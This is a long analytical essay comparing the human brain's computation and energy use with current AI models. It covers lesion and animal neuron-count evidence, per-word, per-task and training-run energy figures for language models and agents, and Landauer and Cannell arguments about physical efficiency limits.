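Smaller injuries in adults are better evidence of what each region normally does, because an adult brain reorganises less. John Protzko and Roberto Colom reviewed this evidence in 2021 and found that damage to one part of the cortex impairs particular abilities and leaves others intact. No single area seems to be needed for every ability. However, Jan Gläscher and colleagues mapped the injuries of 241 patients in 2010 and found that general ability suffers most from damage to a limited network of frontal and parietal areas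 and the fibres between them.

Some intellectual work depends on cortex outside this network. A person who loses language after a stroke can't review a paper, even if their score on a puzzle test holds up. Forecasters also can't add up the regions that people have survived losing one at a time and treat the total as unnecessary, just as surviving the loss of either kidney doesn't mean a person can lose both. The psychologist Karl Lashley found that rats' learned behaviour declined in proportion to how much cortex he removed, wherever he removed it. In *Beyond scaling*, Werbos and Wack (2026) take this as evidence that intelligence belongs to the whole brain. The human evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, but Lashley's result does count against the idea of a large idle region.

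### Elephants, whales and ravens

Brain size rises with body size across mammals, but large animals aren't smarter than people. One explanation is that a large body needs a large brain to run it. *Are big brains for processing sensory input?* argues that the extra tissue handles sensory data, and that a human brain might gain general ability by giving up some of its sharp senses.

The encephalization quotient is the ratio of an animal's brain size to the size expected for its body. The human quotient is 7 to 8, so a typical mammal of our weight has a brain one-seventh to one-eighth as large as ours. Even if that animal used its entire brain to run its body, the same work would take up only about 13% of our brain. The body-size argument therefore justifies a retained fraction of about 0.87, so the argument is much weaker than people tend to assume when they bring up whales. The quotient also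 isn't a reliable guide to intelligence. Capuchin monkeys have a higher one than the great apes, which are more flexible thinkers.

Neuron counts explain more than brain weight does. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, dissolved the brain of one African elephant and counted its cells. The brain had 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum. The cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human cortex but had only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third as many.

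The elephant is the best evidence that cerebellar neurons add little to reasoning, since it has about 250 billion of them, but it may be a special case. Most mammals have about four cerebellar neurons for each cortical one, while the elephant has 45. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the surplus serves the trunk and very low-pitched calls. The essay on sensory input attributes the surplus to the elephant's sense of smell, but it wrongly places the smell cortex in the cerebellum. In other mammals, the numbers of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum rise together, as one would expect if the two structures worked together.

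Whales are a harder case for the view that cortical neuron counts explain intelligence. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives whales and elephants 6 to 11 billion cortical neurons, fewer than people have. Werbos and Wack cite a count of 37 billion for the pilot whale, twice the human figure. If the higher count is right, cortical neurons alone can't be enough for human-level intelligence. Nobody has recorded from a whale's brain during complex behaviour, so it's hard to say what those neurons do or how clever the animal is.

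Research on birds, however, suggests that planning may need fewer neurons than a macaque has. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported in 2016 that a raven has about 2.2 billion neurons, 1.2 billion of them in the part of its brain that functions like a cortex. A macaque has 6.4 billion in total. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath found that ravens would save a tool, or a token they could exchange for food, for use up to 17 hours later. Critics replied that the birds may not have been planning, because earlier training could have taught them to value these objects.

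Dividing a raven's 2.2 billion neurons by a human's 86 billion would give a retained fraction of about 0.03. The raven shows that 2.2 billion neurons are enough for whatever a raven can do, and it is evidence that good reasoning doesn't need a heavy brain. But ravens don't write software, so a forecaster who applied the figure to human-level AI would need to show that the step from ravens to people takes no additional computation. Comparisons between species mostly suggest that it took a great deal.

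### Movement signals in the mouse cortex

Some newer evidence comes from brain activity rather than anatomy. In 2019 Carsen Stringer and colleagues recorded more than 10,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of awake mice. Much of the spontaneous activity that had looked like noise tracked the animal's behavior, and facial movements predicted part of it, even in darkness. Also in 2019, Simon Musall and colleagues imaged the whole upper surface of the cortex while trained mice made decisions. Movements that the task didn't require, such as whisker twitches, accounted for more of the variation in activity than the task did.

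These studies measure the share of variation in cortical activity that movement explains, not the share of spikes. They therefore don't show that most cortical activity is about fidgeting and could be left out of an AI. For example, a neuron might fire four times a second when the mouse is still and six times when it moves, for an average of five. Movement would explain all of the variation in its firing, but four of the five spikes would occur without movement.

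The same neurons also carry other signals. Stringer's team found that the response to an image was added to the movement signal without interrupting it. The two formed separate patterns across the population, so another area could read out either one. Musall's team likewise found neurons that mixed movement with the decision, so removing those neurons would remove both signals.

It is also unclear whether the finding carries over to primates. Bharath Talluri and colleagues reported in 2023 that body movements explained very little of the activity in the visual cortex of macaques, once they had accounted for how eye movements change the image on the retina. The mouse experiments are weak evidence about reasoning, since the animals had only simple choices to make.

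The link with movement is firmer in the cerebellum. *Synaptic representation of locomotion in single cerebellar granule cells* reports that granule cells in awake mice hardly fire at rest, but that their firing can rise sharply when the animal runs. The researchers could reconstruct the whole sequence of steps from some individual cells. Most granule-cell activity is therefore a decent candidate for subtraction, although there may be little to subtract in someone sitting at a desk.

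### The case for keeping the whole system

The cerebellum does more than control movement. It forms loops with the entire cortex, including the prefrontal areas involved in planning, and Masoli and colleagues list language, emotion and higher cognition among its functions. Damage later in life can impair planning and language and flatten emotion, which is hard to explain if the cerebellum matters only during childhood development. In *Human Purkinje cells outperform mouse Purkinje cells in dendritic complexity*, Masoli, Sanchez-Ponce and colleagues (2024) also found that human Purkinje cells have about 7.5 times as many spines as those of mice, and that in simulations their dendrites could process about 6.5 times as many input patterns. The demands of speech and skilled hand movement might explain this added complexity just as well as the demands of thought.

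The senses are no easier to subtract. Vision takes up roughly a quarter of the human cortex. People who have never seen do intellectual work of every kind, so much of this work doesn't require visual input. But that doesn't show that three-quarters of a cortex is enough, because blind people use the visual cortex for other things. Marina Bedny and colleagues found in 2011 that it responds to language in adults blind from birth. Sighted people may also use it to picture a diagram or mentally rotate a shape, and an AI that has to read charts and screens needs some vision.

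Learning also makes it harder to decide what to subtract. Yu's patient did eventually walk and talk, years late, which may mean that the cerebellum speeds up learning but isn't essential to the finished skill. If so, a forecaster could count it only towards training, like memory consolidation. Werbos and Wack propose that the brain learns by sending feedback signals through the whole system, so that no part can be separated from the rest. Their theory is speculative, but even if it's wrong, a child learns what a cup is partly by seeing and grasping one, and we can't tell from an adult's abilities how much of the brain it took to acquire them.

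The exclusions in the table overlap, so a forecaster shouldn't multiply their fractions together. All of them assume a target of desk work.

| Proposed exclusion | Retained fraction it would justify | Strongest reason against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum, counted by neurons | 0.2 | Most of its neurons have four or five inputs, so they do far less than cortical neurons |
| Cerebellum, counted by energy or synapses | 0.87 to 0.95 | It contributes to language and planning, and perhaps to learning everything else |
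| Cerebellum, taken out of the mechanistic estimate | About 0.5 | The saving comes from an inflated allowance for granule cells |
| One cerebral hemisphere | About 0.5 | The patients reorganised early, and even the successful ones do worse on some tests |
| Tissue that a large body requires | About 0.87 | A mammal of human size also uses its brain to learn and choose |
| Visual cortex | About 0.75 | In blind people it takes on other work, including language |
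| Everything beyond a raven's brain | 0.03 | Ravens can't do most of the tasks in the target |
| Movement-related activity in the cortex | None that anyone can calculate yet | Explained variation isn't a share of spikes, and the same neurons carry other signals |

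## Comparing the brain with current AI models, per task and over training

The better-supported exclusions reduce the estimate of the brain's computation by about half at most. How a forecaster compares the brain with an AI model can change the answer far more. For example, two teams measured the energy used per bug fix by AI agents, which are language models that run commands and read the results in a loop until they finish a job. The agents were almost the same size and worked on the same benchmark, but one team found 52 times as much energy use per fix as the other.

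### What has to match

A fair comparison matches the task and the quality of the result, and counts the energy used for running separately from the energy used for training. Quality matters because models with similar scores can use very different amounts of energy. Yang and Armour tested 86 open-weight models on seven benchmarks in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). Most set-ups used more energy than an alternative that scored at least as well, typically 2.6 to 4.8 times as much and in one case 27 times as much. A forecaster who wants to know what AI can do with a given amount of energy should therefore use the model that needs the least energy to reach the required quality.

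The comparison should also count energy on a comparable basis for the human and the machine. The brain draws 20 watts and the whole body about 100, and an office worker's laptop adds perhaps 50. A seven-hour job therefore takes 140 watt-hours for the brain, 700 for the body, or 1,050 for the body and laptop. Many studies of AI energy use measure only the accelerator chips, or GPUs. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, report that these chips use 50% to 70% of a data centre's energy. Yang and Armour cite Google's production figures, in which total energy use is about 1.7 times that of the active chips.

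Chips need power supplies and cooling much as a brain needs a heart and lungs, so it makes sense to compare the brain with the chips and the body with the data centre. Counting the whole body multiplies the human figure by five, while counting the whole data centre multiplies the machine figure by about 1.7, so the second comparison is about three times more favourable to the machine. Comparing the brain's 20 watts with a whole data centre is the least favourable to AI.

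### Energy per word

People speak at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) compared this with benchmark results for twelve language models on recent Nvidia chips and found that the models used distinctly less energy. The result holds across the range of 100 to 300 words a minute at which most people talk, which gives 4 to 12 joules per word.

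Newer measurements give a similar result. In Chung and colleagues' tests, the average chat response used 184 joules for 717 tokens. At Olin-Ammentorp's rate of two tokens per word, that is about 0.5 joules per word. Adding Google's overhead for the rest of the data centre raises it to 0.9 joules, a seventh of what the human speaker uses.

Two tokens per word is probably too many for ordinary English, which overstates the model's energy use per word. Using speech for the comparison also favors the brain, because people write more slowly than they talk. The brain of someone drafting an essay at 500 words an hour uses 144 joules per word.

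Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole brain because a speaker can't switch off vision or the control of body temperature. That is reasonable for a comparison of energy use. Halving the brain's figure to leave out such functions would still give 3 joules per word, more than three times the chat figure.

Assumptions about batching, which means processing many users' requests on the same chips at once, can reverse the result. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which takes about the same energy whether it is serving one user or a hundred. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as (mb + k)/b, where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the fixed energy for moving the weights and m is the extra energy for each request. The batch shares k, so it adds little to the energy per token when the batch is large but counts in full when there is only one request.

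Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured this effect for a 27-billion-parameter model by metering the entire two-GPU server it ran on. When the model worked on one mathematics problem at a time, it used about 30 joules per token, or 60 per word, ten times the 6 joules per word that a speaker uses. At one chat request a second, it used 5.9 joules per word, about the same as a speaker, and at sixteen requests a second it used 1.8. Language models therefore use less energy per word than a speaker when they are handling many requests, though the brain achieves its figure while serving only one person.

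The difference comes from memory. A synapse stores its strength in the place where the brain uses it, so nothing has to be fetched.

### When the model thinks before it answers

Reasoning models write out long workings before answering. In Chung and colleagues' measurements, problem solving with reasoning averaged 4,625 joules per response, 25 times as much as chat. Responses were ten times longer, and each token also took more energy because long workings fill the chip's memory and leave room for fewer requests in a batch. A single model, Qwen 3 32B, used 95 joules for a chat response and 2,192 for a reasoning one, and its largest possible batch fell from 512 requests to 128.

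For reasoning models, a more useful measure than energy per word is how long a 20-watt brain could run on the energy used for one response. Nobody reads most of the words these models generate, and a person thinking before speaking produces none. The energy for the average chat response would run the brain for nine seconds. The average reasoning response would run it for just under four minutes, or six and a half minutes with data-centre overhead.

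The AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, allows a direct comparison of energy use at a known level of accuracy. Contestants have three hours to solve fifteen problems, and in that time a contestant's brain uses 60 watt-hours. Someone who solves all fifteen therefore uses 4 watt-hours per correct answer, and someone who solves five uses 12. Yang and Armour found that models scoring above 80% used 1.5 to 50 watt-hours per correct answer, counting only the GPUs. With overhead, the range is about 2.6 to 85 watt-hours, from less than a perfect contestant uses to about twenty times as much.

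Part of that spread comes from whether a model reasons before answering. When Yang and Armour switched on a model's "thinking" mode, its energy use rose by an average factor of 3.7. On each of the three classes of hardware they compared, at least one model without thinking mode came within five points of the best score while using between a sixth and a quarter of the energy.

### A day's work

A brain running at 20 watts uses 140 watt-hours on a seven-hour job. The blog post *LLMs are as energy efficient as brains* similarly calculates 135 watt-hours for a 404-minute job, and estimates that an AI would use 50 to 500 watt-hours to do it in under five minutes. The range is wide because the estimate covers token counts from 75,000 to 600,000.

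Researchers have measured the energy AI agents use on smaller jobs, such as those in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs and requests from open-source Python projects. The engineers who vetted the set in 2024 judged that most of the tasks would take a programmer less than an hour, in which the brain uses up to about 20 watt-hours. *Long Live the Librarian!* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.9 watt-hours of GPU energy per task with one model and 16 with another, which makes the agents roughly as efficient as a programmer's brain. Luo and colleagues measured 830 watt-hours per task, enough to run a brain for more than 41 hours.

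Luo and colleagues' figure of 830 watt-hours is 52 times Cho and colleagues' 16, although both models have 27 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues metered the whole server, which accounts for a factor of 1.8. Their agent also wrote about 51,000 tokens per task, compared with 15,000 for Cho and colleagues' agent, which accounts for another factor of 3.3. That leaves a factor of about nine. Luo and colleagues' measurement included the power the server drew while the agent waited for tests to finish, whereas Cho and colleagues counted only what the chip used during each call to the model, and subtracted its idle power. Cho and colleagues also used a chip with much faster memory and stored each weight in half as many bits, so fetching the weights took less time and energy.

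None of these figures is energy per successful fix. *AgentStop* (2026) reports that a failed attempt at one of these tasks on a laptop used about 3 watt-hours, but the small model it tested solved only 18.8% of the tasks. If successful attempts use about as much energy as failed ones, each solved task took about 16 watt-hours.

In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) analysed logs from ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They estimated that the agent used 0.19 kilowatt-hours per working day by one method and 4.9 by another, which is 1.4 to 35 times what the engineer's brain used in seven hours.

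The two methods treat re-reading differently. At every step, an agent's model must take into account everything in the session so far. The provider stores the intermediate results so the model can consult earlier text without processing it again. These cached tokens made up 94.8% of the engineer's total, about 260 for every token the model wrote. The low estimate includes no energy for consulting them, whereas consulting them accounts for about 90% of the energy in the high estimate. Nobody has checked either method against a meter for sessions this long, and Vartziotis and colleagues think their high figure lies toward the top of the plausible range.

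Cho and colleagues' measurements allow a rough check. Their 27-billion-parameter model used 3.5 joules to generate a token, 0.034 to read a new one and 0.002 to read a cached one. At these rates, the engineer's usage over ten weeks would take 4.5 kilowatt-hours, with cached tokens accounting for only 12%. Claude is presumably larger. If it needs about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, roughly seven times as many as the 27-billion-parameter model, and its energy use rises in proportion, the chips would use 33 kilowatt-hours, or 57 with overhead. That is about 1.1 kilowatt-hours per working day, eight times the brain's 140 watt-hours.

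An independent estimate is close to this. For The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather logged eight weeks of his own Claude Code use and estimated that it took 170 kilowatt-hours for 3.2 billion tokens, with a range of 70 to 330. At the same energy per token, the engineer's 0.99 billion tokens would take 53 kilowatt-hours. Hausfather, a heavy user, averaged 3 kilowatt-hours a day, 21 times what a working brain uses. He assumed that a cached token takes a tenth of the energy of a fresh one, because providers charge a tenth of the price. Cho and colleagues measured 4% to 8%, so his assumption looks slightly high but reasonable.

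| Task | What the figure covers | Energy (watt-hours) | How long a 20-watt brain could run on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat response (Chung and colleagues) | Chips, shared | 0.05 | 9 seconds |
| Reasoning response (Chung and colleagues) | Chips, shared | 1.3 | 4 minutes |
| Correct AIME answer (Yang and Armour) | Chips, shared | 1.5 to 50 | 4.5 minutes to 2.5 hours |
| Attempted bug fix (Cho and colleagues) | Chip, during model calls only, without idle power | 2.9 to 16 | 9 to 48 minutes |
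| Attempted bug fix (Luo and colleagues) | Whole server, one agent | 830 | 42 hours |
| Engineer's day with an agent (Vartziotis and colleagues) | Data centre, estimated | 190 to 4,900 | 10 hours to 10 days |
| Heavy user's day with agents (The Climate Brink) | Data centre, estimated | 1,200 to 5,900 | 2.5 to 12 days |

Nobody measured how much work the agents in the last two rows did, so those rows don't show that agents are less efficient than people. If the engineer's agent did eight days of unaided human work each day, its 1.1 kilowatt-hours matched the energy a brain would have used. If it saved an hour, it used more than fifty times as much energy as the brain would have used in that hour. The engineer was also present throughout, so the agent's energy use was in addition to the engineer's. The best current evidence on jobs that agents do alone comes from the bug fixes, where well-run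 models are within a factor of a few of the brain's energy use.

### The child and the video game

Energy comparisons depend on the chips used. Comparing FLOP avoids this but relies on an uncertain estimate of the brain's compute. Ajeya Cotra made a FLOP comparison in Planned Obsolescence in August 2026, while checking her January forecast that AI would play a game like Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps spread over months. In June, Claude Fable finished a later version, FireRed, in about 50 hours, which she thinks is close to what a typical ten-year-old would need.

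Cotra estimates that the child's brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and that a frontier model uses perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. She concludes that Claude seems much more efficient at learning the game. She considers computation the fairest measure because she wants to know how much a system improves over hours of play.

Her two numbers are in different units, so comparing them requires a token count. In 50 hours, or 180,000 seconds, the child's brain performs 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The model reaches the same total after 450 million tokens, or 2,500 tokens a second for 50 hours.

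According to the blog post *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, Anthropic published no token count, step count or number of attempts for Fable's run. A coding session can stand in for the missing token count. Willison (2026) reports that an agent working for 52 minutes read 700,700 new tokens, wrote 148,000 and used 32.5 million cached ones. At that rate, 50 hours of work would use 49 million new and written tokens, or 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a ninth of the child's total. This estimate leaves out the 1.9 billion cached tokens because the model skips most of the computation for them. Counting them at the full rate would put the model at four times the child's total.

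The result for Opus 4.7 is less clear. Its total is lower than that of a child who takes 50 hours only if it processed fewer than about 4,000 new and written tokens per step. In Vartziotis and colleagues' logs, a typical call processed about 1,200, which would put Opus's total at less than a third of the child's. The average was 14,000 because a few calls loaded very long texts, and at that rate Opus's total would be 3.5 times the child's.

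The brain compute estimate adds more uncertainty than the token count does. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the child performs 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, one-eleventh of Fable's total. The result also depends on the retained fraction, f. Fable's advantage disappears if f is below about 0.11, so a forecaster who wrongly discarded 95% of the brain as upkeep would conclude that the child learns with about half as much computation as Fable. If f is 0.5, Fable still uses less than a quarter as much as the child.

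The comparison also reverses when we count energy instead of computation. Fable may well have finished the game with a ninth of the child's computation but more than five times the energy. The child's brain uses one kilowatt-hour in 50 hours. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) takes 10¹² FLOP per joule as a realistic figure for AI hardware in 2026, and at that rate Fable's 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP take 5.4 kilowatt-hours. Fable probably used more than that, because writing tokens is less efficient than reading them. At about two FLOP per parameter for each token, Chung and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter language model got only about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, even at its best batch size.

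Both comparisons leave out what each player had learned before starting the game. Ten years of a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s come to 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, while training a frontier model takes around 10²⁶, about 300 times as much. The model's training data probably also included many Pokémon guides, more than a ten-year-old would have read, so some of its apparent learning may have been recall. Cotra's comparison is a good one for the extra computation needed to get through a new game, but it doesn't show that the model needs less computation than a child to develop the ability to do so.

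### Twenty years of a brain against one training run

A 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) puts recent frontier training runs at around 10²⁶ FLOP. At Sharma's 10¹² FLOP per joule, such a run uses 10¹⁴ joules, or 28 gigawatt-hours, about 8,000 times as much as the brain. Even at the advertised peak of Nvidia's B200 chip, about 4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, the run would use about 2,000 times as much.

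Ostrovsky writes that the final training of xAI's Grok 4 used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans does in a year. That is roughly 17 gigawatt-hours if it means household electricity and about 300 if it means all the energy Americans use, so the comparison is consistent with 28 gigawatt-hours but too loosely worded to confirm it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took far less energy to train, an estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours according to *Exploring subthreshold processing for next-generation TinyAI*. That is about 370 brains' worth.

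The ratio is much smaller in FLOP. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 20 years of brain activity come to 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, the same kind of lifetime total that Cotra's 2020 forecast used as one of its biological anchors. A 10²⁶ FLOP training run is about 160 times larger. The energy ratio is another 50 times larger because, by this estimate, the brain performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule and the machine 10¹². If the estimate of brain compute is too high, the gap in FLOP widens and the gap in FLOP per joule shrinks by the same factor. The energy ratio stays at 8,000 because it doesn't depend on how much the brain computes.

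The comparison also depends on what is counted as learning or training. Olin-Ammentorp argues that learning involves the whole body, which has to move around and gather information, and so counts 100 watts for 25 years. The total is 22 megawatt-hours, which the paper equates with training a 10-billion-parameter model. For AI models, Ostrovsky shows that the final training run takes less than a quarter of research and development computing at each of three companies, with experiments and abandoned models taking much of the rest. At that share, counting all research and development computing would raise the 28 gigawatt-hours to more than 110.

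### Data, and what evolution supplied

Models need so much training mainly because they need so much data. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* contrasts them with toddlers, who learn from many orders of magnitude less. As a generous upper limit, a person who takes in 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would reach 1.4 billion words in 20 years. If a frontier model needs 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process a token and three times that to learn from it, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run covers about 80 trillion tokens, or 40 trillion words, which is about 30,000 times as many as the person takes in.

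The brain, however, performs far more computation per word. Dividing 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP by 1.4 billion words gives 4.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per word, nearly 200 times what the model performs per word in training. Because the model trains on 30,000 times as much data, its total computation is still 160 times the brain's.

People also learn from what they see. If about 6 × 10⁶ bits pass through the optic nerve in each waking second, as Raichle estimates, that adds up to about 300 terabytes over 20 years. The model's 80 trillion tokens are perhaps 250 terabytes of text, so by this measure a person takes in about as much data as the model. But people blind from birth learn without that visual input, which suggests that the brain does get more out of each word than the model does.

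Evolution may explain some of this. A newborn's brain already has a structure that suits it to learning from people and objects, whereas a model starts from random numbers. Altman proposed counting the 100 billion people who have ever lived. At 3.5 megawatt-hours each, their brains would have used more than ten million times as much energy as the 28-gigawatt-hour run.

The energy used by evolution should be counted for both the human and the model, or for neither. Nearly everything the model learns from was written by people whose brains are products of evolution, so the model has inherited the results too. Genes also pass little information between human generations, since the human genome has about three billion letters and fits in less than a gigabyte. Evolution is still a good explanation for why a child needs so little data.

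### One training run, many users

Each person has to learn separately, but a company can train a model once and copy it. If one 28-gigawatt-hour run produces a system that does the work of 8,000 educated people, its training takes no more energy per worker than theirs did. Counting failed experiments and other development raises the break-even number to at least 32,000 people. Ostrovsky reports that ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. A 28-gigawatt-hour run divided among that many users is 28 watt-hours each, about what a brain uses in an hour and a half.

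Weekly users aren't equivalent to workers, and many ask only a few questions, so it is more informative to spread the training energy over use. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the model's development. The brain uses that much in less than two minutes. Human training takes considerable energy on the same basis. For someone who works 1,700 hours a year for 40 years, 3.5 megawatt-hours of training energy is spread over 68,000 hours, which adds about 51 watt-hours to each. A seven-hour job then takes about 500 watt-hours of brain energy, with 140 for the work and 360 for the training.

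Companies replace their models far more often than people retrain, so a model's training energy is spread over a shorter period of use. This hardly affects the comparison for a model with hundreds of millions of users, but it would matter for a specialised model that served a few thousand people for six months.

### The case that brains learn on far less

Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, argue that brains manage lifelong learning, adaptive control and flexible reasoning with orders of magnitude less energy than AI for learning over a lifetime. The comparison of one brain with one training run supports this claim, with an energy gap of more than three orders of magnitude. The data comparison also supports it, though less directly. Chiel and colleagues add that people and animals often learn from a single example, which AI systems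 typically don't.

The claim does not carry over to running a trained system. Well-batched models already use less energy per word than a human speaker. The more energy-efficient models come close to the brain's energy use on mathematics problems, as do the more efficient agents on small programming tasks. The claim also weakens for learning once many people share the trained model, because a forecaster then needs the training energy per unit of work.

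The brain's advantage is clearest when the learning can't be shared. A person who spends 50 hours on a new game uses one kilowatt-hour of brain energy and still has the skill next month. Fable used several times as much energy, and what it learned was held in the text of its session. To keep that knowledge without the text, a developer would have to train the model further, and the usual methods adjust all of its parameters. According to Olin-Ammentorp, the brain updates only the regions involved in an experience, and it keeps working while it does so.

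Much human work depends on this kind of learning. A new employee spends months learning how one office operates, and that knowledge is of little use elsewhere. An AI that had to learn each workplace separately, on its own hardware, would lose the savings from both batching and shared training. The server that Luo and colleagues dedicated to a single agent drew an average of 1,406 watts, 70 times as much as a brain.

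## Using physical limits to judge how far machines can improve

Physics partly determines how far machines can close such gaps or surpass the brain. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and several writers have used that minimum to estimate both how much the brain computes and how much better chips could get. Their estimates of the remaining hardware gains range from tenfold to several millionfold, mostly because they define the limit differently.

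### Landauer's principle

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer can't erase information without giving off heat. A memory cell that might hold 0 or 1 has two possible states. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, leaves only one, so the cell's entropy (a measure of how many states a system could be in) falls. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the cell must give off enough heat to raise the entropy of its surroundings by at least as much. The minimum heat per erased bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins.

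Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature (310 kelvins). Carlsmith's limit method divides the brain's 20 watts by that figure, which allows at most 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second.

Converting erasures into FLOP/s is harder. An ordinary computer that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and keeps only an 8-bit result erases at least eight bits, so on 20 watts it could perform at most 9 × 10²⁰ multiplications a second. Existing digital multipliers also erase intermediate results, about 512 bits per multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 10¹⁹.

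These figures limit a computer that runs on the brain's energy, but they limit the brain itself only if it computes in a similar way, which in principle it might not. For example, factoring the product of two primes needs no erasures, because each product comes from only one pair of primes, yet it can take an enormous number of FLOP. More generally, a machine can do any computation reversibly if it keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs, which takes modestly more time and memory. The limit method therefore has to assume that a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce such an operation.

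Both are plausible. Perception discards a huge amount of information, since the brain has to reduce the trillions of photons reaching the eye to something like "dodge left". But Paul Christiano pointed out to Carlsmith that if evolution had found useful reversible operations, brains might have relied on them from the start. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, also thinks the brain may contain nearly reversible processes that contribute to computation, according to *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), an interview published by Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that employed Carlsmith.

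The heat that the brain's parts give off is better evidence. A cortical spike dissipates 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ kT, and one ATP molecule releases about 25 kT, some 36 times Landauer's minimum. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do computation equivalent to one FLOP. If so, and if the brain uses a rough maximum of 2 × 10²⁰ ATP per second, its computation is equivalent to at most 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith acknowledges that this argument hardly uses Landauer's principle.

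The bound of 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is seven million times the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that he thinks is probably enough. In Open Philanthropy's notes of another interview, the physicist Jared Kaplan compares such a bound to using the world's population to cap the number of fraudulent votes in an American election, but he still finds it a useful reply to people who say that nobody has any idea how much the brain computes. The bound also makes the 10²⁵ FLOP/s and more that some emulation researchers have proposed look unnecessary for matching the brain's abilities.

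The energy of real nerve signals gives a much tighter figure. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) used about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules for sending a signal one millimetre, and one millimetre for the average length of a connection. Ten watts would then support about 2 × 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second, which is close to the top of the usual counts of synaptic events.

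### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky had claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude less efficient than thermodynamics allows. In 2022 Jacob Cannell argued that it is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for a machine of its size. If Yudkowsky was right, hardware could improve a millionfold after matching the brain. Cannell estimated that this would take perhaps two decades at existing rates of progress, though AI systems designing their own chips might do it much faster. If Cannell was right, little of this improvement would be possible. The argument attracted so little scrutiny at first that *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* offered money to anyone who reviewed its physics.

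His calculation has four steps.

1. **Reliable bits.** Landauer's minimum, about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature, applies to a switch so slow or so unreliable that it is useless. (An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.) If E is the energy of the switch, heat flips it by accident with probability e^(−E/kT). At 0.1 electronvolts that is about one time in fifty, and at 1 electronvolt about once in 10¹⁷. Cannell therefore takes 1 electronvolt as the price of a reliable bit, some 50 times Landauer's figure.
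2. **Wires.** He treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and charges one bit's energy for every tile a signal crosses. This gives about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, which matches the wires in real chips. By his estimate the brain has a million kilometres of wiring that carries ten bits a second, so it needs at least 1 watt for reliable signalling.
3. **Synapses.** An analogue device represents a number by the amount of charge that flows, and random variation in that flow limits its precision. Multiplying to 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 charge carriers, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second, the brain's synapses need 0.1 to 1 watt.
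4. **Size.** A synapse that handles 100,000 charge carriers needs roughly as many molecules, and real synapses are only modestly larger than that. A smaller brain would have shorter wires, but it would also have less surface through which to lose heat. Cannell calculates that a brain a tenth as wide, producing the same heat and cooled only by radiation, would reach about 1,180 kelvins.

The brain's 10 to 20 watts is then only about ten times the physical minimum. Cannell estimated that the graphics chips of 2021 were also within one or two orders of magnitude of their own limit. He concluded that matching the brain would use up most of the improvement available to conventional hardware.

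### The dispute over bits and wires

A later reply argued that the brain is nowhere near thermodynamic limits. Holding a bit securely takes 1 electronvolt, but a machine can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, losing only the Landauer limit of 0.02 electronvolts. An 8-bit digital multiplication could therefore take less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with the roughly 6,000 that Cannell allowed for an analogue one. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

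Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which don't recover the energy, and conceded that he should say "limits for conventional computation". He added that hardly anyone was working on computers that do recover it. Light can carry signals with little loss, but its wavelength is about a thousand times too large for the short connections that make up most of a chip. Superconducting wires have to be kept very cold. He thought that replacing every connection longer than a tenth of a millimetre with an optical one might save a factor of two.

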